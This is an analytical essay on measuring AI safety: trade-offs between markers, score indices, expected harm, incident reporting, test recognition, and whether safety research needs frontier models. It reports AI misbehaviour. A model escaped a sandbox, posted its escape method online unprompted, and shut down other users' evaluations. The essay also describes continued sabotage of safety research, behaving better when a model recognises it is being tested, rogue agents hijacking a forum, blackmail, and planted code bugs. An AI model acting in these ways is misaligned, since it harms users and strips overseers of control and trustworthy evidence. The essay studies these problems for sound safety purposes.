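| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Bias | Agreeing with stereotypes | Agreement rose by 150% |

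Training could have produced much of this pattern just by making the models more likely to say yes. In the ethics test, the models had to answer yes or no to whether each of 983 actions was against human morality. All of the actions were wrong, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. In the bias test, the models had to answer whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. Yes was the biased answer, so the same tendency would worsen that score. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to a tendency to agree with users, but they treat the ethics result as a real gain. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would have shown whether it was.

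Greater compliance might also explain the privacy result, since the test asks the model directly for the secret. The toxicity result instead reflects the training data, in which about 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers therefore taught the models some toxicity, and training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers then taught them to avoid it.

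The evidence that a pleasant manner conflicts with factuality is stronger. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

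The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. (The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.)

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from three points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who reported only capability and refusals would have missed the increase in errors.

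### Whether the conflicts apply to current systems

Most of these models are too small or too old for their results to apply to a product released in late 2026. The hospital study used a network with two convolutional layers for its images, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that the studies it cites cover specific tasks rather than general-purpose AI. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that size alone doesn't make models more trustworthy. But Bai and colleagues, whose preference data Li's team used, found that the same training reduced capability in small models but not in large ones. Only an experiment on large models can show whether bias and truthfulness follow the same pattern.

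Some of the conflicts have causes that apply to models of any size. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, so accuracy will drop most for facts and groups with few records, as VaultGemma's poor trivia score suggests. The warmth experiment is the best evidence on larger models, because errors increased at every size tested.

Another limitation of these experiments, which more computing power wouldn't fix, is that the researchers usually tried to improve one property without protecting the others. Companies can train for several at once. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues added truthfulness to the skills that their safety training protected, they recovered nearly all of the factual accuracy lost through that training. The studies show that a developer can damage one marker by improving another, though not how much of that damage is unavoidable, so buyers need to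 see all the markers.

### Three ways to combine the results

The strictest rule requires every measure to improve, so a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another. But with several tests, chance alone can easily make one measure seem worse.

A more practical version sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, say five points, and requires the error range to rule out anything worse. A developer then can't pass by running a test too small to detect a loss, because a wide error range makes the result inconclusive.

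Another rule is to set a minimum for each marker. This also prevents a high score on one marker from making up for a very low score on another, and it lets a buyer accept a small drop on a marker that stays above its minimum. However, someone has to choose the minimums, which should depend on the use and on the model's capability. Minimums also can't rank two models that both pass.

Averaging always produces a ranking, which is why it is popular. The Risk Index, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced in late 2025, averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover:

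- helping with biology questions that could have dangerous uses
- giving in to jailbreaks
- overconfidence on very hard academic questions
- lying under pressure, measured by MASK
- deception and other unethical conduct in the text games of MACHIAVELLI
- harmful actions in a second set of text adventure games

Claude Opus 4.5 was then the safest model, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the Center's text and vision capability indexes but only ninth on the risk index, so the risk index can at least show that the most capable model isn't the safest.

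But an average can hide a severe failure. Take two invented models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score on jailbreaks | 30 | 95 |
| Risk score on each of the other five tests | 30 | 10 |
| Average (lower is safer) | 30 | 24 |
| Worst score | 30 | 95 |

Model Y has the better average even though almost any attacker can break it, and its good behaviour in text games is little protection once that happens. One remedy is to publish the worst score next to the average. Another is to convert each risk score r to a safety score of 100 − r, multiply the six together and take the sixth root. This gives 70 for X and 56 for Y, which ranks X as safer. The ranking changes because a very low score reduces a product much more than it reduces a sum.

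The choice of tests also implicitly sets the weights in the index. Two of the six tests use text games, so they make up a third of the index, while privacy and over-refusal have no test of their own and get no weight. The overconfidence test may partly reward capability. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, the gap between confidence and accuracy halves, even though the model expresses no more doubt than before.

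### Should safety and capability rise in step?

Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI-45° Law, the idea behind SafeWork-R1, is a recommendation for the whole course of AI development rather than an observed regularity. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. It allows some deviation from the line.

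Yang and colleagues argue that AI capability is far ahead of protection. Developers mostly add protections after building a model and finding its weaknesses, and a defence designed for one kind of system seldom works for another. Safeguards added late can also make a model less flexible and less useful. Yang and colleagues call the result "crippled AI", systems that are powerful but fragile, and warn that it could cause serious harm and undermine public trust.

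The concern is reasonable, but the angle has no fixed meaning because the axes have no common unit. Suppose a new model doubles its time horizon from 10 hours to 20 and halves the share of dangerous requests it fails to refuse, from 2% to 1%. The direction of progress depends on how we write down the same facts:

| Capability gain | Safety gain | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 percentage point | 6° |
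| 1.25 working days of eight hours | 1 percentage point | 39° |
| 1 doubling of the horizon | 1 halving of failures | 45° |

Anyone can show that safety is keeping up with capability, or that it isn't, by choosing a suitable scale, and Yang and colleagues don't specify one. Even with agreed scales, equal rates of progress would not close an existing gap, since a model that starts below the line and moves parallel to it stays just as far below.

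Expected harm would be a better link between the axes. If each failure by the new model does twice as much damage as one by the old model, failures must become half as common just to keep total harm from rising, assuming people use both models equally. This defines how fast safety must improve, although the damage is hard to estimate.

Another part of the proposal does not depend on the diagonal. Yang and colleagues would set "yellow lines", warning thresholds beyond which a model needs stricter testing and safeguards. A model would reach these before "red lines" such as helping to develop weapons or replicating without human control. In effect, this sets minimum requirements that rise with capability.

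### A verdict on two releases

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads customers' email and acts on it. It can keep its current model or switch to one of two new releases, A and B. Before looking at any results, the company sets a minimum for every marker and decides to reject any release that scores more than five points below the current model on any measure. All scores are percentages, higher is better, and the ranges are 95% error ranges.

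| Measure | Minimum | Current model | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: tasks completed | None | 60 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 | 66 ± 2 |
| Factuality: answers without a false claim | 80 | 82 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 | 86 ± 2 |
| Robustness: completed tasks that still succeed after rewording | 80 | 84 ± 2 | 91 ± 2 | 85 ± 2 |
| Security: attacks resisted | 85 | 90 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Privacy: scenarios without a leak | 70 | 78 ± 4 | 85 ± 4 | 77 ± 4 |
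| Interpretability: cases a monitor judges correctly from written reasoning | 65 | 70 ± 4 | 76 ± 4 | 71 ± 4 |
| Over-refusal: harmless requests answered | 90 | 94 ± 2 | 97 ± 2 | 93 ± 2 |

The averages are 79.7 for the current model, 83.9 for A and 81.7 for B, so A would rank first on an index. To find out which changes are real, the company needs the error range of each difference. If the errors are independent, the range is ±2.8 points (√(2² + 2²)) for most rows and ±5.7 for privacy and interpretability.

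Release A is better than the current model on six measures, and all six gains are larger than their error ranges. But 24% of attacks on it succeed, up from 10% for the current model, and that increase is five times the error range. This lowers the average score by only two points, while the other gains raise it by six. The company should still reject Release A, because it falls far short of the security minimum and strangers can send email to this assistant.

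Release B meets every minimum, even at the lower end of each range. It is clearly better on capability, factuality and security. Its robustness and interpretability scores are each one point higher, and its privacy and over-refusal scores are each one point lower. All four of these differences could be due to chance. B is not a joint improvement under the strict rule, because two scores fell.

It is more useful to compare each change with the five-point limit. The worst plausible loss on over-refusal is 3.8 points, which the company can accept, but on privacy it is 6.7, which is over the limit. The company should therefore run about twice as many privacy scenarios on both models, which will shrink the range to about four points either way. If the measured loss is still one point, that will be just enough to rule out a loss of more than five, and the company can switch to B.

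Until then, B's developer can fairly call it more capable, more factual and more secure than the current model, but not better in every way. A different customer could reasonably choose A, such as a publisher that uses a model only to summarise its own archive. The model would read no text from outsiders and couldn't take actions, so the publisher could set a much lower minimum for security and benefit from A's other gains.

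## Checking whether better scores mean less harm in use

In the last example, Release B fell for 6% of attacks and the model it would replace fell for 10%. If the company switched to B and then let it handle three times as much email, more attacks would probably succeed than before, because attackers would have more chances. Test scores measure how a system behaves per task. The harm it does in use also depends on how many tasks people give it and how much damage each failure causes:

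expected harm = number of tasks × incidents per task × average damage per incident

Here is the calculation for two invented models:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times as many |
| Incidents per million tasks | 50 | 10 | One fifth |
| Incidents a month | 50 | 100 | Doubled |
| Average damage per incident | $1,000 | $2,000 | Doubled |
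| Expected damage a month | $50,000 | $200,000 | Four times as much |
| Expected damage per task | 5 cents | 2 cents | 60% less |

The new model misbehaves a fifth as often per task, yet expected harm rises fourfold, since 10 × 2 / 5 = 4. To keep expected harm from rising, the developer would have had to cut misbehaviour per task to a twentieth of the old model's rate.

A customer with one task to do is still better off with the new model. Damage per task is the right figure for choosing between products, but a regulator has more reason to look at total damage. Neither figure includes the benefits of nine million extra tasks. The average damage per incident can also miss rare disasters. If one incident in 10,000 costs $10 million, it adds $1,000 to the average, but a developer could easily go years without seeing one.

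### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

The three factors are connected because people give more work to a system that seldom fails and check it less. Anthropic described this effect in April 2026, when it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date", with a clear lead on nearly every alignment measure the company has. It also says the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

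Anthropic explains this by comparing models to mountain guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder and more remote climbs. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Users often find its work harder to follow, and they are tempted to give it more access and less supervision because it is so useful.

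Anthropic's evidence fits this explanation. In a simulated test, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model tested. In monitored internal use, it tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. But the company also saw a few dozen significant incidents. During one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful.

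All of the most severe incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview. Those versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so worse behaviour per task can't explain the incidents. But not every test showed an improvement. When outside testers placed the models partway through sabotaging safety research, the later of two Mythos Preview versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The set-up was artificial, because in real use a model would have to start the sabotage itself.

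Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considers separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would get past the company's monitoring and security. Better safeguards can therefore offset some of the added risk. Anthropic reached its rating by judgement rather than by multiplying measured quantities, so the evidence supports the direction of the change better than its size.

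### Whether failures become more severe

The doubling of damage in the table is an assumption. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured something related, which is how harmful models' outputs are when their safety training fails. It collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models without using jailbreaks, by giving each model a legitimate-looking job that required examples, such as testing a program that detects fake news. The models often made up harmful examples.

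The severity score is the average of an automated grade between 0 and 1 and the rate at which GPT-4o mini judged the model's output more harmful than a rival's. Ma and colleagues compared this score with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of capability. The correlation was +0.35, and one that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two were unrelated. The variety of harmful content correlated more strongly with capability, at +0.55, which would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that both severity and variety grow with capability, but only the result for variety is statistically significant. The published figures imply that the comparison covered only about 18 models.

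Comparing models within one family avoids some of the differences between developers. In the Qwen 3.5 family, severity was 0.45 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 0.40 for 9 billion, 0.66 for 27 billion and 0.63 for 122 billion. The two smallest models produced milder content, but severity did not keep rising with size.

These scores describe text rather than actual damage. A convincing scam email hurts nobody until someone sends it, and an agent could delete a hospital's records without writing anything offensive. For agents, severity depends heavily on what people let them control, which Ma and colleagues did not study. They also did not measure how often safeguards fail, which jailbreak costs reflect more closely.

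### What incident counts leave out

The number of recorded AI incidents can rise whether systems are becoming safer or more dangerous, because it also depends on how much people use them. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. If use of AI doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by only a quarter, they rose by 24%.

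In the invented example, incidents doubled even though the new model misbehaved a fifth as often. A reader who saw that increase accurately recorded in a database could wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had got worse.

The count also depends on how incidents are collected. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but favours prominent cases and English-language media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Totals for past years also change as people add older cases.

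Many incidents are weak evidence of whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Stanford HAI's examples include antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, but also scammers who used deepfake videos to impersonate the actor Jin Dong. Better training of Grok could prevent such posts but not such scams.

A survey of businesses comes closer to measuring a rate because it has a known number of respondents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of them reported an AI incident. Among those businesses, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Businesses may have used AI more in 2025 or become better at noticing problems, so this doesn't settle the question either.

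Incident counts depend heavily on what companies decide to report, as OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*). On September 16, OpenAI published a reporting procedure and six reports of behaviour from the previous six months in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. These were the first reports under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

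OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A chart of these reports by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, even though some of the incidents were months old. A chart by date of occurrence would avoid that problem, but the latest months could look safer than they were because some incidents might still be undiscovered. On either chart, a competitor that published no reports would appear to have had no incidents.

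A single report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had tested for, even if it doesn't show how often that failure happens. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations as a reason for greater uncertainty.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results have a different weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 5% of real situations of a given kind, but behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 20% of tests, it will misbehave in 4% of them, while a newer model that recognises 60% will misbehave in only 2%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had halved, although it would be just as common in real use.

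Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into short text descriptions to check whether Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. It found signs of this in about 29% of conversations in its main behavioural tests. The signs appeared in 7.6% of individual turns in those conversations, compared with about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions by staff. The model usually did not mention its suspicion, so a monitor that read only its written reasoning would have missed most cases.

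If the model had behaved perfectly in the 29% of conversations and normally in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.4 times the measured rate. That correction is too small to reverse a large improvement. But the average may not apply where it matters most, because recognition was especially common in some tests, such as those that threatened the model with shutdown or gave it great autonomy in high-stakes situations. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on those tests.

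Researchers tested the effect directly by taking an early version of the model and weakening the internal signals associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped with more harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The altered model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Opus 4.6. Recognising tests therefore made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but probably doesn't explain its whole advantage. This conclusion is tentative because, as Anthropic acknowledges, nobody has shown that the technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real.

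It's unclear whether models get steadily better at recognizing tests as they become more capable. Anthropic had not applied its new method to earlier models. When outside testers asked models to tell real usage data from imitations, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time, Opus 4.6 76%, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 66%. But in one set of tests where models weren't asked whether they were being tested, Sonnet 4.6 raised the possibility most often. Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Opus 4.8 again found "concerning hints" of test recognition.

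### Evidence that would close the gap

The most useful figure would be the number of incidents per million real tasks, sorted by severity. Measuring real use also avoids the problem of models recognizing tests, which is why Anthropic relies on monitored use by its own staff. But ordinary work includes few extreme or hostile situations, so those still require artificial tests.

Showing that serious incidents are rare takes a lot of data. If a developer sees none in n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Showing that they happen less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tasks without one, and a monitor that catches every incident. Real monitors miss some. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 72% of invented examples of misaligned reasoning. If it caught the same share of real incidents, 100 detected cases would imply about 139 in total.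 Developers should also compare models on similar work, since customers may give a new model harder and riskier tasks than they gave the old one.

Staged release lets a developer gather this evidence while the possible damage is still limited. If the first users complete 30,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be one in 10,000, which would mean 1,000 serious incidents in ten million tasks. The developer should therefore expand access in steps and measure again after each one.

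A short trial is not enough to check for harm in use. Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours with a small group. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic gives several reasons why the test missed it: its automated tester imitated very long sessions poorly, rare behaviour takes many sessions to find, and a small group uses a model in fewer ways than a whole company does.

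Incident reports would be much more informative if each included the number of tasks in the same period and the share of them that the developer monitored. They should also cover near misses and give the dates when the incident happened and when someone noticed it. In the European Union, companies report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public, and misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm fits none of the reporting categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Regulators could publish combined incident rates without naming the customers involved.

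Outside auditors could check that a company's monitors work and that it counts incidents and tasks honestly. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Auditors need access to records of real use as well as to the model. In an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring caught it.

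## Deciding whether safety research needs more capable models

Outside auditors can't check a company's newest models without access to them. How fast AI should advance depends partly on whether other safety research also needs the most capable models. If it does, slowing capability growth would slow safety research too. Otherwise, a slowdown would give safety researchers time to catch up.

### Two positions, and how they have shifted

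Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company exists largely because its founders thought safety researchers had to work on the most capable systems. It gives four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other to help a human judge, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and problems change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic admits that working on such models creates a "difficult trade-off", since research meant to improve safety could also speed up the release of dangerous technology.

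Sam Altman made a similar case the same year in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. But he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise.

In a 2023 TIME essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that capability was running "vastly, vastly ahead" of both alignment and people's understanding of what happens inside models. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Some critics of the companies go further and hold that safety and capability progress are largely separate, but the essay does not claim this.

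Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Altman in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He agreed that safety and capability are often connected, but argued that if capability stopped advancing, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do, for example on interpretability. Altman and Soares therefore disagree mainly about how much useful work researchers can still do with existing models.

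By September 2026 the companies' leaders had moved closer to their critics on speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower growth in capability and Altman agreed, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman has also said that no company, including OpenAI, has really solved alignment, according to a Chinese summary of his views, *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车* (黄, 2026). Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

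These statements are consistent with what the companies said in 2023, since someone can believe that safety research needs the best models and still want those models to improve more slowly. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman then made the same promise. With that access, outsiders could study the most capable models without anyone having to build a more capable one.

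### A count of 521 contributions

A 2026 analysis tested the dispute against 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how far each one's main result depended on the most capable models of its time. It scored 477 and left out 44 for lack of evidence. The analysis also looked separately at the 96 contributions in the top quarter by citations per year.

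| Score | What the main result depended on | All 477 | 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No AI model at all (1), or a weaker model was enough (2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the result also held below the top level | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The most capable models were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

A study of AI agents that resort to blackmail scored 3. It included leading models such as Claude Opus 4, but the weaker DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed, in 79% of the main trials. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* scored 4 because the company had demonstrated its method only on o1.

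The second example shows that a score of 4 can overstate the need for the best models. *SAVeR²* has since applied a closely related idea to a model with seven billion parameters, training it to reason about danger before it answers. But the 2.7% may also be too low, because researchers without access to the best models could not publish work that required them, and the analysis can't count unpublished research inside companies. Among contributions with authors at leading AI companies, 6.1% scored 4, compared with 1.1% of the others.

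The scoring needs more checking. The author labelled only ten contributions by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on five. Every disagreement was by one level, and none involved a score of 4, so nobody has tested the model's accuracy on the most important category. When the model scored a sample of 100 under more lenient or stricter instructions, the share scoring 4 ranged from zero to 5%, and the share scoring 3 ranged from 30% to 40%. The finding that researchers rarely needed the most capable models is therefore firmer than the finding that stronger models helped with a third of the work.

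Seven of the 13 contributions that scored 4 were in the most-cited quarter. If citations reflect importance, the best models matter more than the overall figure suggests. But citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to importance. Leading companies took part in 36.3% of the contributions but 52.0% of the highly cited ones, and a famous name or model may attract citations by itself.

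A larger limitation is that the scale compares each contribution with the best models of its own time. A paper from 2025 that used GPT-4o counts as work on a weaker model, although GPT-4o had been a leading model the year before. Before 2023, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2. The share fell to 61.3% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had arrived and given researchers something new to study, and it has changed little since. The results are good evidence that most safety researchers don't need the newest models, but much weaker evidence that safety research would have done as well if capability had stopped improving years ago. The analysis also doesn't estimate cause and effect.

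### What a slowdown would hold up

The need for more capable models differs greatly between kinds of safety research. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Most contributions on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Work on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%, which makes sense because a model too weak to evade supervision is a poor test of it. A halt to capability progress would probably do little to hinder theorists, but it would affect people who design controls for future models rather more.

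Weaker models can also give misleading results, as Bai and colleagues' small models did on how much capability is lost to safety training. This supports Anthropic's argument about scale. But researchers can study how a result changes with size by comparing existing models, without needing a still larger one each time.

More capable models also help as research assistants, for example by describing neurons. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who once thought a slowdown was pointless. The observer changed their mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. On this view, useful AI assistants are a reason to slow down, because researchers can get more done in each extra month.

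New models also bring new problems, such as written reasoning that reveals less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers could solve ten safety problems in a year with today's models. Next year's models would let them solve 13 but would add five new problems, so the total would fall by eight instead of ten. Even if more capable models help safety research, they make us safer only if the extra problems they help solve outnumber the new ones they create.

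### When safety research speeds up capability

Safety research can also make AI more capable, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Their main example is training on human feedback. People prefer answers from smarter models, so a model that learns which summaries or programs people like may become better at summarising and programming. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on the last two because accuracy is a general capability.

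They recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves its safety target and how much it improves general capability, then favour methods that improve the balance between them. This is stricter than checking a benchmark's capability correlation, because it tests the method itself. In a separate post, Hendrycks and a co-author apply the idea to several research aims:

| Research aim | How general capability affects it | How it affects general capability |
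|---|---|---|
| Models that avoid gaining power | Probably makes it harder, because seeking power works better for more capable models | Reduces it somewhat |
| Honesty | Little sign that it helps, and it may make deception easier | Little effect if researchers leave accuracy aside |
| Moral decision-making | Helps | Little effect unless the model learns what users like |
| AI research in moral philosophy | Helps | Little effect if confined to ethics, large if it extends to research in general |

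Some researchers argue that they must advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that other people will advance capability anyway. The second reply is sound for one researcher in a fast-moving industry, but it would be weaker if the whole industry slowed down.

Their test could also have missed the side effect in the case they discuss. Training InstructGPT on human feedback lowered its benchmark scores but made people prefer its answers. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have found no gain in capability, although the product had become much easier to sell. Measuring the side effects of safety research therefore means checking both the model's test scores and how much more people want to use it.

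Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, has defended that research. He argues that researchers can't learn how the method fails until someone has built it, and that more ambitious proposals such as debate use the same technical parts. Anthropic also counts the method as safety research and says that without it, the company could not have done its later work on Constitutional AI, which trains models with less human feedback.

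Christiano also thinks the side effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as human feedback, which companies would have adopted eventually. Deliberately making AI less useful might also leave people unaware of what it could do, making progress later but more abrupt. His "wild" guess was that the work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

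One critic replied that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, and that this was mostly due to human feedback. Christiano thought the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Neither claim is based on a measurement, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without human feedback.

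If companies would have adopted the method anyway, the early work on it did less good as well as less harm. If others would have developed it a year later, the early work added a year of commercial use and a year of experience with the method's failures. Which matters more depends partly on when the most useful safety research happens. Christiano expects most of it to happen when models are close to posing serious risks, so extra time before then is worth less. Soares thinks there are years of work still to do on existing models, so he has more reason to regret any acceleration. Christiano does not treat all progress on human feedback as progress on alignment, and says that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

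### What customers reward

One advantage of safety methods that also improve capabilities is that companies have a reason to use them. Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledge that models trained to avoid gaining power could be less valuable, and that competition would discourage their use. By contrast, a method that makes an agent more dependable may earn back its cost.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that concerns about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff at leading AI companies and government institutes. It describes progress on these problems as both a safeguard and a way to enable innovation. For example, a company that won't let an agent handle its invoices may allow it once the agent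 reliably resists instructions hidden in them, and the developer that solved the problem gets the contract. thezvi argues that AI companies invest far too little in safety even on commercial grounds, and would sell more if they did more.

However, customers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. Suppose an agent loses a customer's file in one task out of 1,000, costing the customer $100, and damages a stranger's website in one task out of 10,000, costing the stranger $1,000. Each kind of failure costs an average of ten cents per task. Customers would pay up to five cents more per task for an agent that lost half as many files, but they have no direct reason to pay more for one that damaged half as many websites. If the developer halves only the file losses and customers then use the agent twice as much, customers' total losses return to their original level, while strangers' losses double.

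Customers may also overlook failures too rare or too well hidden to show up in a trial. An agent that sabotages one task in a million would pass almost any customer's test. Some safeguards also annoy customers, as when a model refuses a harmless request. The market can therefore reward reliability, defences against prompt injection and low over-refusal, but do little for research on misuse against third parties or on models that pursue unintended goals.

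Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that research is not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They identify standards and adoption as the main barrier for tools that detect AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which a more capable model would not remove. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has called for a national law that would require developers to test their most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. Such a law could make developers address harms that their customers would not pay to prevent.
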